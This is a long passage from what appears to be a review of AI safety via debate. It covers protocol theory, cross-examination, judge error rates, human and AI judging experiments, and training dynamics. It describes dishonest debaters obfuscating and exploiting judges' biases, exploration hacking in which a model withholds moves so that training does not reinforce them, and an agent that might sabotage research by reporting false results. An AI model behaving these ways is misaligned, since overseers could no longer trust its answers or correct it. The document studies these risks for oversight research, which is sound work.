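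The proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose Alice's claim is false. The agreed rule produced that claim from her sub-answers, but would have produced the opposite from the correct ones. Her errors therefore change the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because otherwise Alice would have lost already. Bob therefore picks one of her errors with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice must then defend a false sub-claim, to which the same argument applies. After d levels, the probability that she has lost or that the judge is looking at a false answer is at least ρ^(−d).

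With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob catches a false claim at least once in 64 runs on average. Since an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, the organisers can repeat the debate and treat a single loss as proof of a false claim. They need 293 runs to be 99% sure of catching a false claim. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom of the argument. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same argument, but the debaters would have to write out and search all 970,299 claims.

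One loss proves that Alice lied only if the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at the bottom, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 runs about 95% of the time. The organisers would have to compare loss rates instead, and a liar's guaranteed minimum loss rate of 1.6% is not far above 1%.

### When every step is essential

The sensitivity test depends on an argument's structure, regardless of whether the argument is true. If a conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims, an error in any one of them overturns it, so each sub-claim gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is q. With a limit of 4, Alice loses as soon as she gives an argument with five essential steps, even if all five are known to be true.

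Raising the limit allows such arguments but removes the protocol's advantage. With three levels of twenty essential steps each, a random search catches a false claim once in 8,000 runs. The bottom level has only 8,000 claims, so the organisers would do as well to check them all.

The number-adding debate has the same structure, since the total depends on the sums of both halves. For a list of 1,024 numbers, an opponent that can add picks the half with the false sum nine times and wins the first debate. An opponent that picks at random may succeed only once in 512 debates. This gap comes from the ability to find the flaw, and it doubles each time the list doubles in length.

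Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural. They argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on imprecise human judgement at every step and collapses if any one judgement is wrong. This is convincing for the social science in their example, but less so for a long contract or a safety-critical program, where one wrong clause or line can ruin the whole no matter how much supporting evidence there is. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by having debaters supply proofs that a computer can check and saving debate for the claims that need human judgement.

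Alice can also gain by exaggerating the support for a true claim. Suppose 55 of the 99 papers support the claim. The claim is true, but if Alice honestly says "55", she fails the test with ρ = 4 and is certain to lose. If she says "66", she has lied about eleven papers, but in a debate with one level Bob picks one of those only a sixth of the time, so she wins five debates out of six. Repeating the debate would soon expose her, but then both the honest and the exaggerated justifications would lose. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of exaggeration, because it guarantees only that honesty wins when Alice has an honest argument with low sensitivity, and that the judge is protected against false conclusions.

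### What the opponent still has to learn

Prover-estimator debate and the 2026 protocol both discourage false claims, but they require very different things of the opponent, Bob. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a strategy that makes lying unprofitable for every strategy Alice might use, but his strategy can depend on hers. In the 2026 protocol, a single strategy for Bob works against every strategy of Alice's. Rock-paper-scissors has only the first, weaker property, because every move has a winning reply but no move beats all the others.

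The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. If Alice changes how she obfuscates, Bob may need new probabilities. So for the guarantee to apply, Bob has to learn during training to respond each time Alice finds a new way to lie, as Christiano predicted the other player eventually would.

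The proof gives little help with this. It constructs Bob's strategy by starting with even probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, which may take exponential computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run the procedure. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but he has to be found by other means in training. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. One attempt to train language models this way with reinforcement learning revealed a mismatch between the theory and what such training produces.

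The bound behind "limited size" can also be very large. If ρ = 4, d = 3, and the aim is for Alice to answer more than 95% of questions correctly, one factor in the bound on Bob's size is about 655 million, before counting the factor for the number of sub-claims. The bound may be far from tight, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a Bob of practical size would be good enough.

In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters if Alice has a suitable honest argument. Bob solves a standard optimisation problem and makes a random choice. He needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to know which are false, and an ordinary program could play his part if the agreed rule is explicit. Bob therefore never has to learn to challenge, which was the hardest part of Christiano's story. The threat exists from the first day of training, and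 a much more capable Alice can't escape it by hiding the flaw from Bob.

Alice must still learn from being challenged. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a liar may win 63 of 64 single debates, while an honest debater wins all 64. This difference is a weak signal unless training rewards Alice for the combined result of many runs. Alice must also learn to find honest arguments with low sensitivity, which is harder than being honest.

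The two guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. The guarantee of Li and colleagues holds for each question separately, while the theorem for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over the questions used in training. Alice could therefore still be wrong about a small share of those questions, and the theorem allows that share to include the important ones.

### Why a better protocol may not help

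Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose an argument has d levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. Then a protocol must consult human judgement at least 0.98 × ρ^d times to tell whether the conclusion is true with an error rate of at most 1%. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 63 times. Their own protocol takes 293 runs, a few times more, but both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^d.

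The reason is that some set of claims could overturn the conclusion, yet a checker who looks at only a few claims will rarely look at any of them. If somebody reversed the truth of only those claims, the checker would usually see nothing different and give the same verdict, which would now be wrong. This holds even if Bob is honest, sees the whole argument and works with the judge.

The result depends on treating human judgement as a black box, which the parties can question but can't look inside. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* links this to a requirement, credited to Irving and Marshall (2025), that oversight protocols should "relativise", meaning that their guarantees should still hold when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Many famous results don't relativise. For example, a single powerful system can convince a limited judge of anything in PSPACE without an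 opponent, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that this theorem becomes false once the problem involves questions to a black box. They use competition between two debaters to make up for the loss.

Looking inside the black box would allow stronger protocols, but Li and colleagues find this implausible for people, since it would mean something like reading the code that produces a person's judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for black-box problems that use a single system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols need either a computation that tolerates errors in a small share of the judgements, which is close to the condition in Li and colleagues' own work, or judgements with a simple algebraic structure, which human opinions are unlikely to have.

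The lower bound has a more promising gap. It counts Bob's queries to the black box along with the judge's, but leaves out what Bob may know by other means, such as how to add. Barnes hoped in 2025 for a protocol that could detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw. Such a protocol could accept a long proof about a test for primes, where mathematical concepts let a debater see quickly whether a step is right. It could also reject a list of ranges that supposedly contain no factor. Li and colleagues leave open whether any protocol can use Bob's knowledge this way.

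## Whether the judge sees the flaw once it is challenged

An opponent can find the false sub-claim, challenge it with rounds left, and still lose because the judge gets the last round wrong. The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues requires very little work from the opponent, but it also depends on the judge reaching a correct verdict on the last disputed claim. A dishonest debater can cause a wrong verdict by keeping that claim too vague to judge, or by steering the debate to a question that people tend to get wrong.

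### A claim that changes its meaning

One of OpenAI's 2019 physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

The argument is that the iceberg's displacement increases and that an increase makes the water spill over. Each claim is true on some reading of "the iceberg", but no reading makes both true. If the word means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more ice is under water once the air has gone. But that ice has taken the place of the air, so the water doesn't rise and the second claim is false. If the word means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase.

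The debater can therefore escape either challenge. If the opponent disputes the first part, the debater can say it meant the ice alone, and if the opponent disputes the second, it can say it meant the ice and the air. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. The tactic works with any claim that is true but useless on one reading and useful but false on another.

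The honest debater can try to explain the trick to the judge, but in OpenAI's debates this didn't work reliably within a few hundred characters. The judge also can't just rule against whoever is vague, because honest debaters are vague too. In the iceberg debate, even "weight" had two reasonable meanings, which differed slightly because air helps hold the iceberg up.

Narrowing the dispute can make the problem worse. Each new round separates one claim from the argument around it, which removes some of the context that showed what the claim meant. The team ran into this ambiguity when it made debaters commit to specific claims to try to stop them from changing the subject.

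### Cross-examination step by step

The team's remedy was to let a debater question earlier versions of its opponent:

1. The debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent answers. The copy is in the state the opponent was in just after writing that text, so it knows nothing of what came later.
3. The debater may put the same question to perhaps ten such copies, which can't communicate with one another.
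4. Having seen the answers, the debater decides what to challenge. It can also show the judge one of the exchanges in place of an argument.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copies whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If they mostly answer "only the ice", the debater challenges the step to the conclusion, since water spills over only if the total displacement increases. If they mostly answer "both", the debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If the answers conflict, the debater shows the judge the conflict.

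Questioning the copies forces them to commit to one meaning because they don't know which part the honest debater will attack. To keep using both meanings, they would have to choose the answer that suits a challenge nobody has made yet. They can refuse to answer, but then the honest debater can quote the refusal, and the team hoped that judges would punish it. The questioning also happens outside the main debate, so it adds little to what the judge has to read.

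Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team designed substitutes. In one, an unexpected answer returns the debate to the earlier round, where the opponent must settle on a meaning before the debate continues. In another, which the team had not yet tried, each side has a second member who sees only the early rounds and answers in place of the copy. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave no figures.

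They also worried about training. Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players think alike and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Anything that helps teammates coordinate also helps their opponents predict them. The team suspected that the game has no equilibrium. If so, an argument about what debaters do at equilibrium would not apply.

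### From PSPACE to NEXP

By the 2018 theorem, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems in which a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be exponentially long, too long to fit in any transcript.

One example is a computation with 2ⁿ steps, where the computer's state at each step is also too large to write down. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the state halfway through. If the descriptions were complete, the honest debater could repeatedly challenge the half that contains the error and isolate a single wrong step after n challenges, or forty for a trillion steps. But any description short enough for the judge fits an enormous number of states. After two rounds, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the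 disputed stretch are all vague, so the dishonest debater can interpret them to make whichever half is challenged come out right.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the debating model, as it was at the start of the debate, for one binary digit of the state at any step. If the copies give one answer more than half the time for each digit, those majority answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody writes it out. The honest debater can predict the copies' answers because it is a copy of the same model, so it can narrow the error down to half of the record, then a quarter, and so on until it reaches a single step.

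At that point, if the dishonest debater stands by the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes a digit, the honest debater asks earlier copies for that digit until one of them contradicts the change.

The proof assumes a very powerful honest debater, one that knows everything its opponent knows and can find an error in an exponentially long record. Cross-examination therefore stops a liar from moving a flaw around, but it doesn't help with a flaw that neither debater can find. Two copies of a real model also might not know each other's answers if each uses its computing time to prepare its own side.

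### One wrong verdict among a hundred

Even when the question is definite, the judge can answer it wrongly. Suppose the judge errs on 1% of narrow questions, and an argument rests on 100 of them, but the judge rules on only one. If the debate reached that one at random, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the judge would get at least one of the 100 wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A debater that knows which questions the judge would get wrong, and can steer the debate to one of them, would therefore get a wrong ruling about 63% of the time.

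A dishonest debater can exploit the judge's errors by challenging a true sub-claim that the judge will wrongly reject, or by building a false argument whose flaw is in a claim that the judge will wrongly accept.

The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose the next topic, which gave it this power. That seems the right assumption for training, because the organisers don't know which debater is lying and so can't give the choice to the honest one.

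This changes the case for greater depth, because if every claim splits into two, each extra round doubles the number of narrow questions the liar can target. The table gives the chance that the judge would get at least one of them wrong.

| Rounds of splitting | Narrow questions | Judge errs on 1% | Judge errs on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 27.5% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 128 | 72.4% | 12.0% |
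| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64.1% |

When the chance that the judge gets at least one question wrong is small, it roughly equals the number of questions times the error rate. Another round of splitting doubles the number of questions, so it protects the judge only if the questions become so much easier that the error rate falls by more than half. This happens when a long sum is split into steps like 1 + 8, which almost nobody gets wrong. It may not happen with a judgement about whether a study is trustworthy, since the smaller questions can be just as much a matter of opinion.

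Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all come from one misconception, fewer arguments contain errors, but those that do contain many. The liar can choose an argument that relies on the misconception, so the smaller number of flawed arguments is less reassuring than it would be if arguments were chosen at random.

Adding judges helps with careless slips, but not with mistakes that all the judges would make. If three judges each err independently 1% of the time, their majority errs about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of misjudging at least one of 100 questions drops from 63% to about 3%.

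### An allowance for human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, deals with the mistakes people share. As before, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, but Bob may also overrule the human judge on a small fraction ε of questions, which he must choose in advance. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive the worst possible set of errors of that size.

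This favours arguments with more support than they need. In the earlier example, a claim needs the support of 50 of 99 papers. If Alice can show 66, Bob has to overrule 17 verdicts to defeat her. If she can show only 50, he has to overrule just one.

But the proposal doesn't say which questions ε is a fraction of. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may lead them to strange questions that come mostly from that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions debaters ask would avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to show that people answer those questions well.

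An allowance measured over all the questions a person might face can also be far too large. The 99 questions about papers are a tiny fraction of that total, so Bob could overrule the verdict on every one and still have most of his allowance left. One commenter made a similar objection with an example about computer programs. If Bob chooses which verdicts to overrule after seeing which program the debate is about, he can overrule every verdict that bears on it.

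Another commenter asked how to measure ε when there are no known answers to compare with the judge's. A reply suggested having larger and more expert teams check some questions, or raising ε until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method sets ε by how much error debate can guard against while remaining useful, so it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

### What OpenAI's human debates found

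Barnes and colleagues set a target of more than 90% accuracy but report no accuracy figure for either free conversation or the structured rules. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how dishonest debaters avoid being caught than of how often honest debaters win.

The judges lacked information and skill. The team chose physics problems because they require concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing, so a judge might not recognise a flaw even when a debater pointed it out. The team also noticed that the honest debater did worse when it could only attack the dishonest argument than when it presented its own. This is a difficulty for Christiano's argument, which relies mostly on the challenge, and it is one reason the 2019 rules have both sides present arguments and raise objections.

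The team first planned to show transcripts to many online workers and compare their verdicts with the answers they gave before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, right or wrong. It dropped the plan partly because the workers rushed. Later researchers have made much the same comparisons.

### When the judge lacks information

Most early successes came from tasks in which the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid a source text from the judge in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models judge correctly, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. Human judges in that study reached up to 88% accuracy.

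In such a task, a debater can win a dispute by showing the judge a verified quotation. The judge needs to read it and see that it is relevant to the question, but doesn't need to follow difficult reasoning.

Debate helped less reliably when the judge could see all the information the debaters had. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that in this setting, judges who saw a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. Debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

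Two later studies tested whether debate helps people who start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both with access to reference sources, argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy version, only one copy argued, for a randomly chosen side.

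*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For example, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded some research and lost interest. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments involved 507 people, and the researchers also tested several AI models as judges.

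The table shows how often judges were right before and after debate or consultancy. The AI judges in it had no instructions about what to believe.

| Task and judge | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, people | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
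| Science and technology, GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Science and technology, Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |

In both studies, people judged more accurately after a debate, but not after hearing from a single adviser. Since one debater always defended the true side, the accuracy after debate is also the honest debater's win rate. The liar therefore won three in ten debates about COVID-19 and more than four in ten about science and technology. The honest debater had a real advantage, but its win rate was far short of OpenAI's target and even further from the near-certainty that a long chain of challenges requires.

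An opponent seems to help most by keeping a false argument from persuading judges who started with the right answer. In the COVID-19 study, when a consultant argued for the wrong side to such a judge, the judge was persuaded about half the time. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates.

These comparisons favor debate in one respect, because the researchers gave the consultant the wrong side about half the time, which made believing it a poor strategy. In ordinary use, an AI system is right much more often than that. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) let 192 people consult GPT-3.5 on hard two-choice questions, and also showed half of the people a short argument for each side. Those who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model was right 75% of the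 time on its own, so a person who always accepted its answer would have done at least as well as either group.

### When the judge lacks skill

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge doesn't have. Their results with AI judges fit this, since those judges probably had many of the facts already. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat worse after the debates, although that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to slightly below the level of guessing.

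In another version, the researchers told AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, even though half of each transcript argued for the truth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers told judges both to keep to the assigned view and to change it for a good enough reason, so some may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see the flaw.

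Tasks in which the judge has all the information it needs are a cleaner test of its skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which saw the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

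The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored judges by a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although in one the gain shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no difference in the other two. Where debate helped, most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. A critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input itself.

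In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also summarised the critic's statement as testimony instead of checking it. Without a critic, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the cases it judged correctly. With a critic, it did so in 16–31%. The three successful judges did their own checking in 78–100% of the cases they judged correctly, with or without a critic.

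This is close to a direct test of whether a judge recognises a flaw once somebody points it out. It suggests that a true objection works only if the judge is able and willing to check it. The experiment can't show which of these problems mattered, because it had only five pairs and both problems occurred in the same two pairs. These critics were also free to agree with a correct solution, so they put less pressure on the judge than a debater who has to attack the truth.

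### Whether more rounds helped

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the proposed solution and each side's opening statement. In the three pairs where debate worked, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and its score hardly changed. The other two studies with before-and-after results ran every debate for three rounds, so they don't show whether a longer debate would have helped.

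Christiano's argument relies on later rounds to expose what earlier ones leave hidden. The experiment's result is weaker evidence against it than it first appears, because the rebuttals kept arguing about the whole solution instead of narrowing the dispute to one sub-claim. The result shows that further argument adds little once the judge has seen a good objection, but not whether narrowing the dispute would help a judge who can't check the first objection. OpenAI's human debates did narrow disputes in this way, but they have no published accuracy figures, so they can't show whether it helps.

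### Rhetoric and speaking order

A judge can have all the evidence and still respond to how a debater presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue about who committed the crime in a detective story. One accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, using the same evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, using fallacies, or emphasising information the judge had seen first.

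Across 369 human judges, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The sample was too small to show which technique worked. The researchers had also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result shows what deliberate manipulation can do rather than what an ordinary debate contains.

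Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may exist because the two stories in the second group were harder. The average of the two figures may be more worrying, because it is about what judges would get by guessing between two suspects.

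Some judges resisted the manipulation. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Neither comparison shows that training judges would work, because people who notice manipulation or rely on physical evidence may already be better judges. Still, both suggest instructions for judges that would be easy to test.

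Combining verdicts is another possible defence. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. In panels of copies of one model, judges switched from a right answer to a wrong majority's answer more often than the reverse. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. The difference is what one would expect if copies share their mistakes, and it makes a panel of identical models a weak safeguard.

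Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. A debater trained to win could find such tricks on its own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome of training unless the rules restrict the debaters.

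## Whether training teaches debaters to challenge and to be honest

For Christiano's prediction to come true, training has to reward challenges and honest justifications at every stage. The reward is weak at the start, when both debaters make many mistakes, and it may become weak again at the end, when few lies remain to catch.

### When both debaters still make mistakes

Early in training, a debater with the right answer often defends it badly. Suppose a justification for a wrong answer always contains an error, and one for a right answer contains an error with probability a. Two debaters give opposite answers, and the judge learns that one of them, picked at random, has made an error. The chance that this debater's answer is wrong is 1/(1 + a). If a is 80%, the chance is 56%, barely better than guessing. Once a has fallen to 5%, the chance is 95%.

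Demski's point that catching one debater in a lie doesn't show that the other is right therefore matters most early in training. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, a successful challenge still earns the full reward from the start. But a debater with a right answer and a faulty justification also loses, so the rewards hardly favour right answers at first.

The gap between how often wrong and right answers lose to a challenge also depends on the opponent's skill. Suppose the opponent exposes 20% of errors and a is 80%. Wrong answers then lose to a challenge 20% of the time, and right answers 16% of the time. It takes about 740 debates of each kind to distinguish this gap from chance (at two standard errors). If the opponent later exposes 90% of errors and a is 5%, wrong answers lose 90% of the time and right answers 4.5%, and a handful of debates is enough. Progress may therefore be slow for a long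 time and then speed up.

Early debates can also lack disagreement, because the debaters are usually copies of one network and tend to give the same answer whether or not it is right. Christiano suggested drawing new answers until two differ, or moving on to another question. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another the other 5%, two draws differ about one time in ten. He also suggested a bonus for varied answers, and trainers could phase out the bonus later.

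### When there is little left to challenge

If training succeeds, the opponent encounters fewer lies. If one debate in a thousand contains a lie, a batch of 512 debates contains none about 60% of the time. Most updates then give the opponent no reward for spotting lies, but they still change the network for other reasons, so its ability to spot lies can fade.

Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that if training is unstable, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an opponent that happens to lie. Training would reward that lie, and dishonesty would spread until debaters relearned how to counter it.

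The judge may get out of practice too. Kosoy pointed out that once most answers are good, a judge can get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments. Demski thought that judges who vote for the likelier answer give a poor signal at the start and end of training, so debaters learn only in the middle.

Besides planting false claims, trainers can keep old, dishonest versions of the debaters for the opponent to practice against. Both methods maintain the opponent's ability to challenge lies, but only lies that someone already knows about.

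### Lying and checking in turn

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it or settle there. The inspection game shows how training can keep missing an equilibrium. With its earlier figures (a check costs 0.1 and every other stake is 1), the only equilibrium has the debater lying in 10% of debates and the opponent checking 50% of claims. Away from that point, each side's best move depends on the other's current habits:

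| Lying | Checking | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Below 50% | Both rise |
| Above 10% | Above 50% | Lying falls, checking rises |
| Below 10% | Above 50% | Both fall |
| Below 10% | Below 50% | Lying rises, checking falls |

The last row leads back to the first. How far the rates swing depends on how the players learn. In replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the player's average. If x is the lying rate and y the checking rate, the quantity x^0.1 · (1 − x)^0.9 · y · (1 − y) stays constant, so the two rates follow a closed loop. On the loop where lying peaks at 40%, it falls to about 0.4% before returning to 40%, while checking swings between 27.5% and 72.5%. If learning happens in steps of a fixed size, as it does in practice, the swings grow with each cycle.

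Averaged over one full loop, the debater lies in exactly 10% of debates and the opponent checks exactly 50% of claims. These averages match the equilibrium, though play at any given moment may be far from it. A fall in lying is therefore poor evidence that training has finished, because a trainer who stops at an arbitrary point could end up with a debater that lies 40% of the time, or one that lies 0.4% of the time but would lie more if training continued.

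The cycle becomes calmer if the opponent adapts fully before each small update to the debater. Lying then stays near 10%, because the opponent starts checking everything as soon as the rate goes higher. This supports the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update the estimator several times for every update to the prover. If checking takes no effort at all, the cycle disappears and lying dies out, as Christiano predicted. But forgetting could bring the cycle back, because maintaining a skill that fades without use takes effort.

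### Learning among countless possible statements

Each player in the inspection game has two moves, but a debater can choose any sentence. If a statement is n bits long, a player has N = 2ⁿ possible moves, far too many to try one by one. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether players can still learn to play well in games this large.

Chen and colleagues measure learning by regret. A player's regret after T rounds is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the single best move, chosen in hindsight, in every round. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When this happens for both players in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

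The results assume an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. The paper cites an earlier result that an efficient learner's regret can still be of order √N even with an exact oracle. If the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before choosing, expected regret is at most of order √(T ln N), with one call to the oracle per round. The noise helps because an opponent can exploit a predictable learner.

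For statements of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, √N is a 151-digit number, while ln N is 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret then falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The huge number of possible statements is therefore not an obstacle in itself.

The paper's own theorem adds an algorithm that also limits internal regret, the most a player could have gained by replacing every use of one particular move with another. Limiting internal regret matters mainly when the players' rewards aren't strictly opposed, because limiting ordinary regret then guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium. The algorithm calls the oracle many times each round, but the number of calls depends on T, not N.

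These theorems don't resolve the hardest parts of Christiano's argument. They are about average play, so play can still cycle as it does in the inspection game. They also assume that someone can find the best reply among all possible statements, which includes finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The best reply is whatever the judge rewards most, so the equilibrium is honest only if the judge and the rules make honesty the most rewarded strategy.

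Chen and colleagues tried the idea on 100 reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. They added noise to the scores that the debaters saw, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. The judge was right more often with both changes than with neither (one-tailed p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because they tested three variants. The experiment also involved no training, since the debaters were following prompts.

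### What a safety argument would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developer has to defend four claims:

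1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a small share of questions.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a somewhat higher limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim is closest to Christiano's prediction, but seeing rewards level off doesn't establish it. Rewards level off when small changes no longer help, and a much better challenge may still exist that the model almost never tries. Training can't reinforce a challenge the model never makes. If the model would make the winning challenge once in a million debates on average, the chance of it appearing in 100,000 debates is under 10%.

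A model could also avoid a good move on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For instance, an opponent might hold back counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models aren't passing up much reward, but they don't yet know how to get it.

One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls. This would test Christiano's prediction quite directly, since a debater that still depends on unchallenged flaws should start losing. But Alice would also lose if Bob learned to mislead the judge, so someone would have to check why she lost.

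Continued training deals with changes in the questions and with models that behave well only during training. The agent's answers and actions become subjects of new debates, and the developer retrains the models every k steps. Let ρ be the largest loss a single bad decision can cause. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions is at most of order ρk√T, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls tenfold between 10,000 decisions and a million. This limit is useful only where ρk is small compared with what is at stake, because later training cannot make up for a disastrous decision.

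Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Their sketch still helps in interpreting experiments because it separates whether the debaters have become good at the game from whether being good at it makes them right. These questions are easy to confuse when scores rise.

### Early attempts to train debaters

Most experiments on judges used models that hadn't been trained to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned a Llama model to win debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and a debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. After training, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate. Earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant gain.

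The result shows that training can make debates more informative, but the experiment's design limits what we can conclude about honesty. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that debaters could quote verified passages from the story, so the judge had some reliable evidence in every debate. And because the researchers assigned the sides, a debater with the wrong answer couldn't learn to give the right one, so training could only help the honest side win more often.

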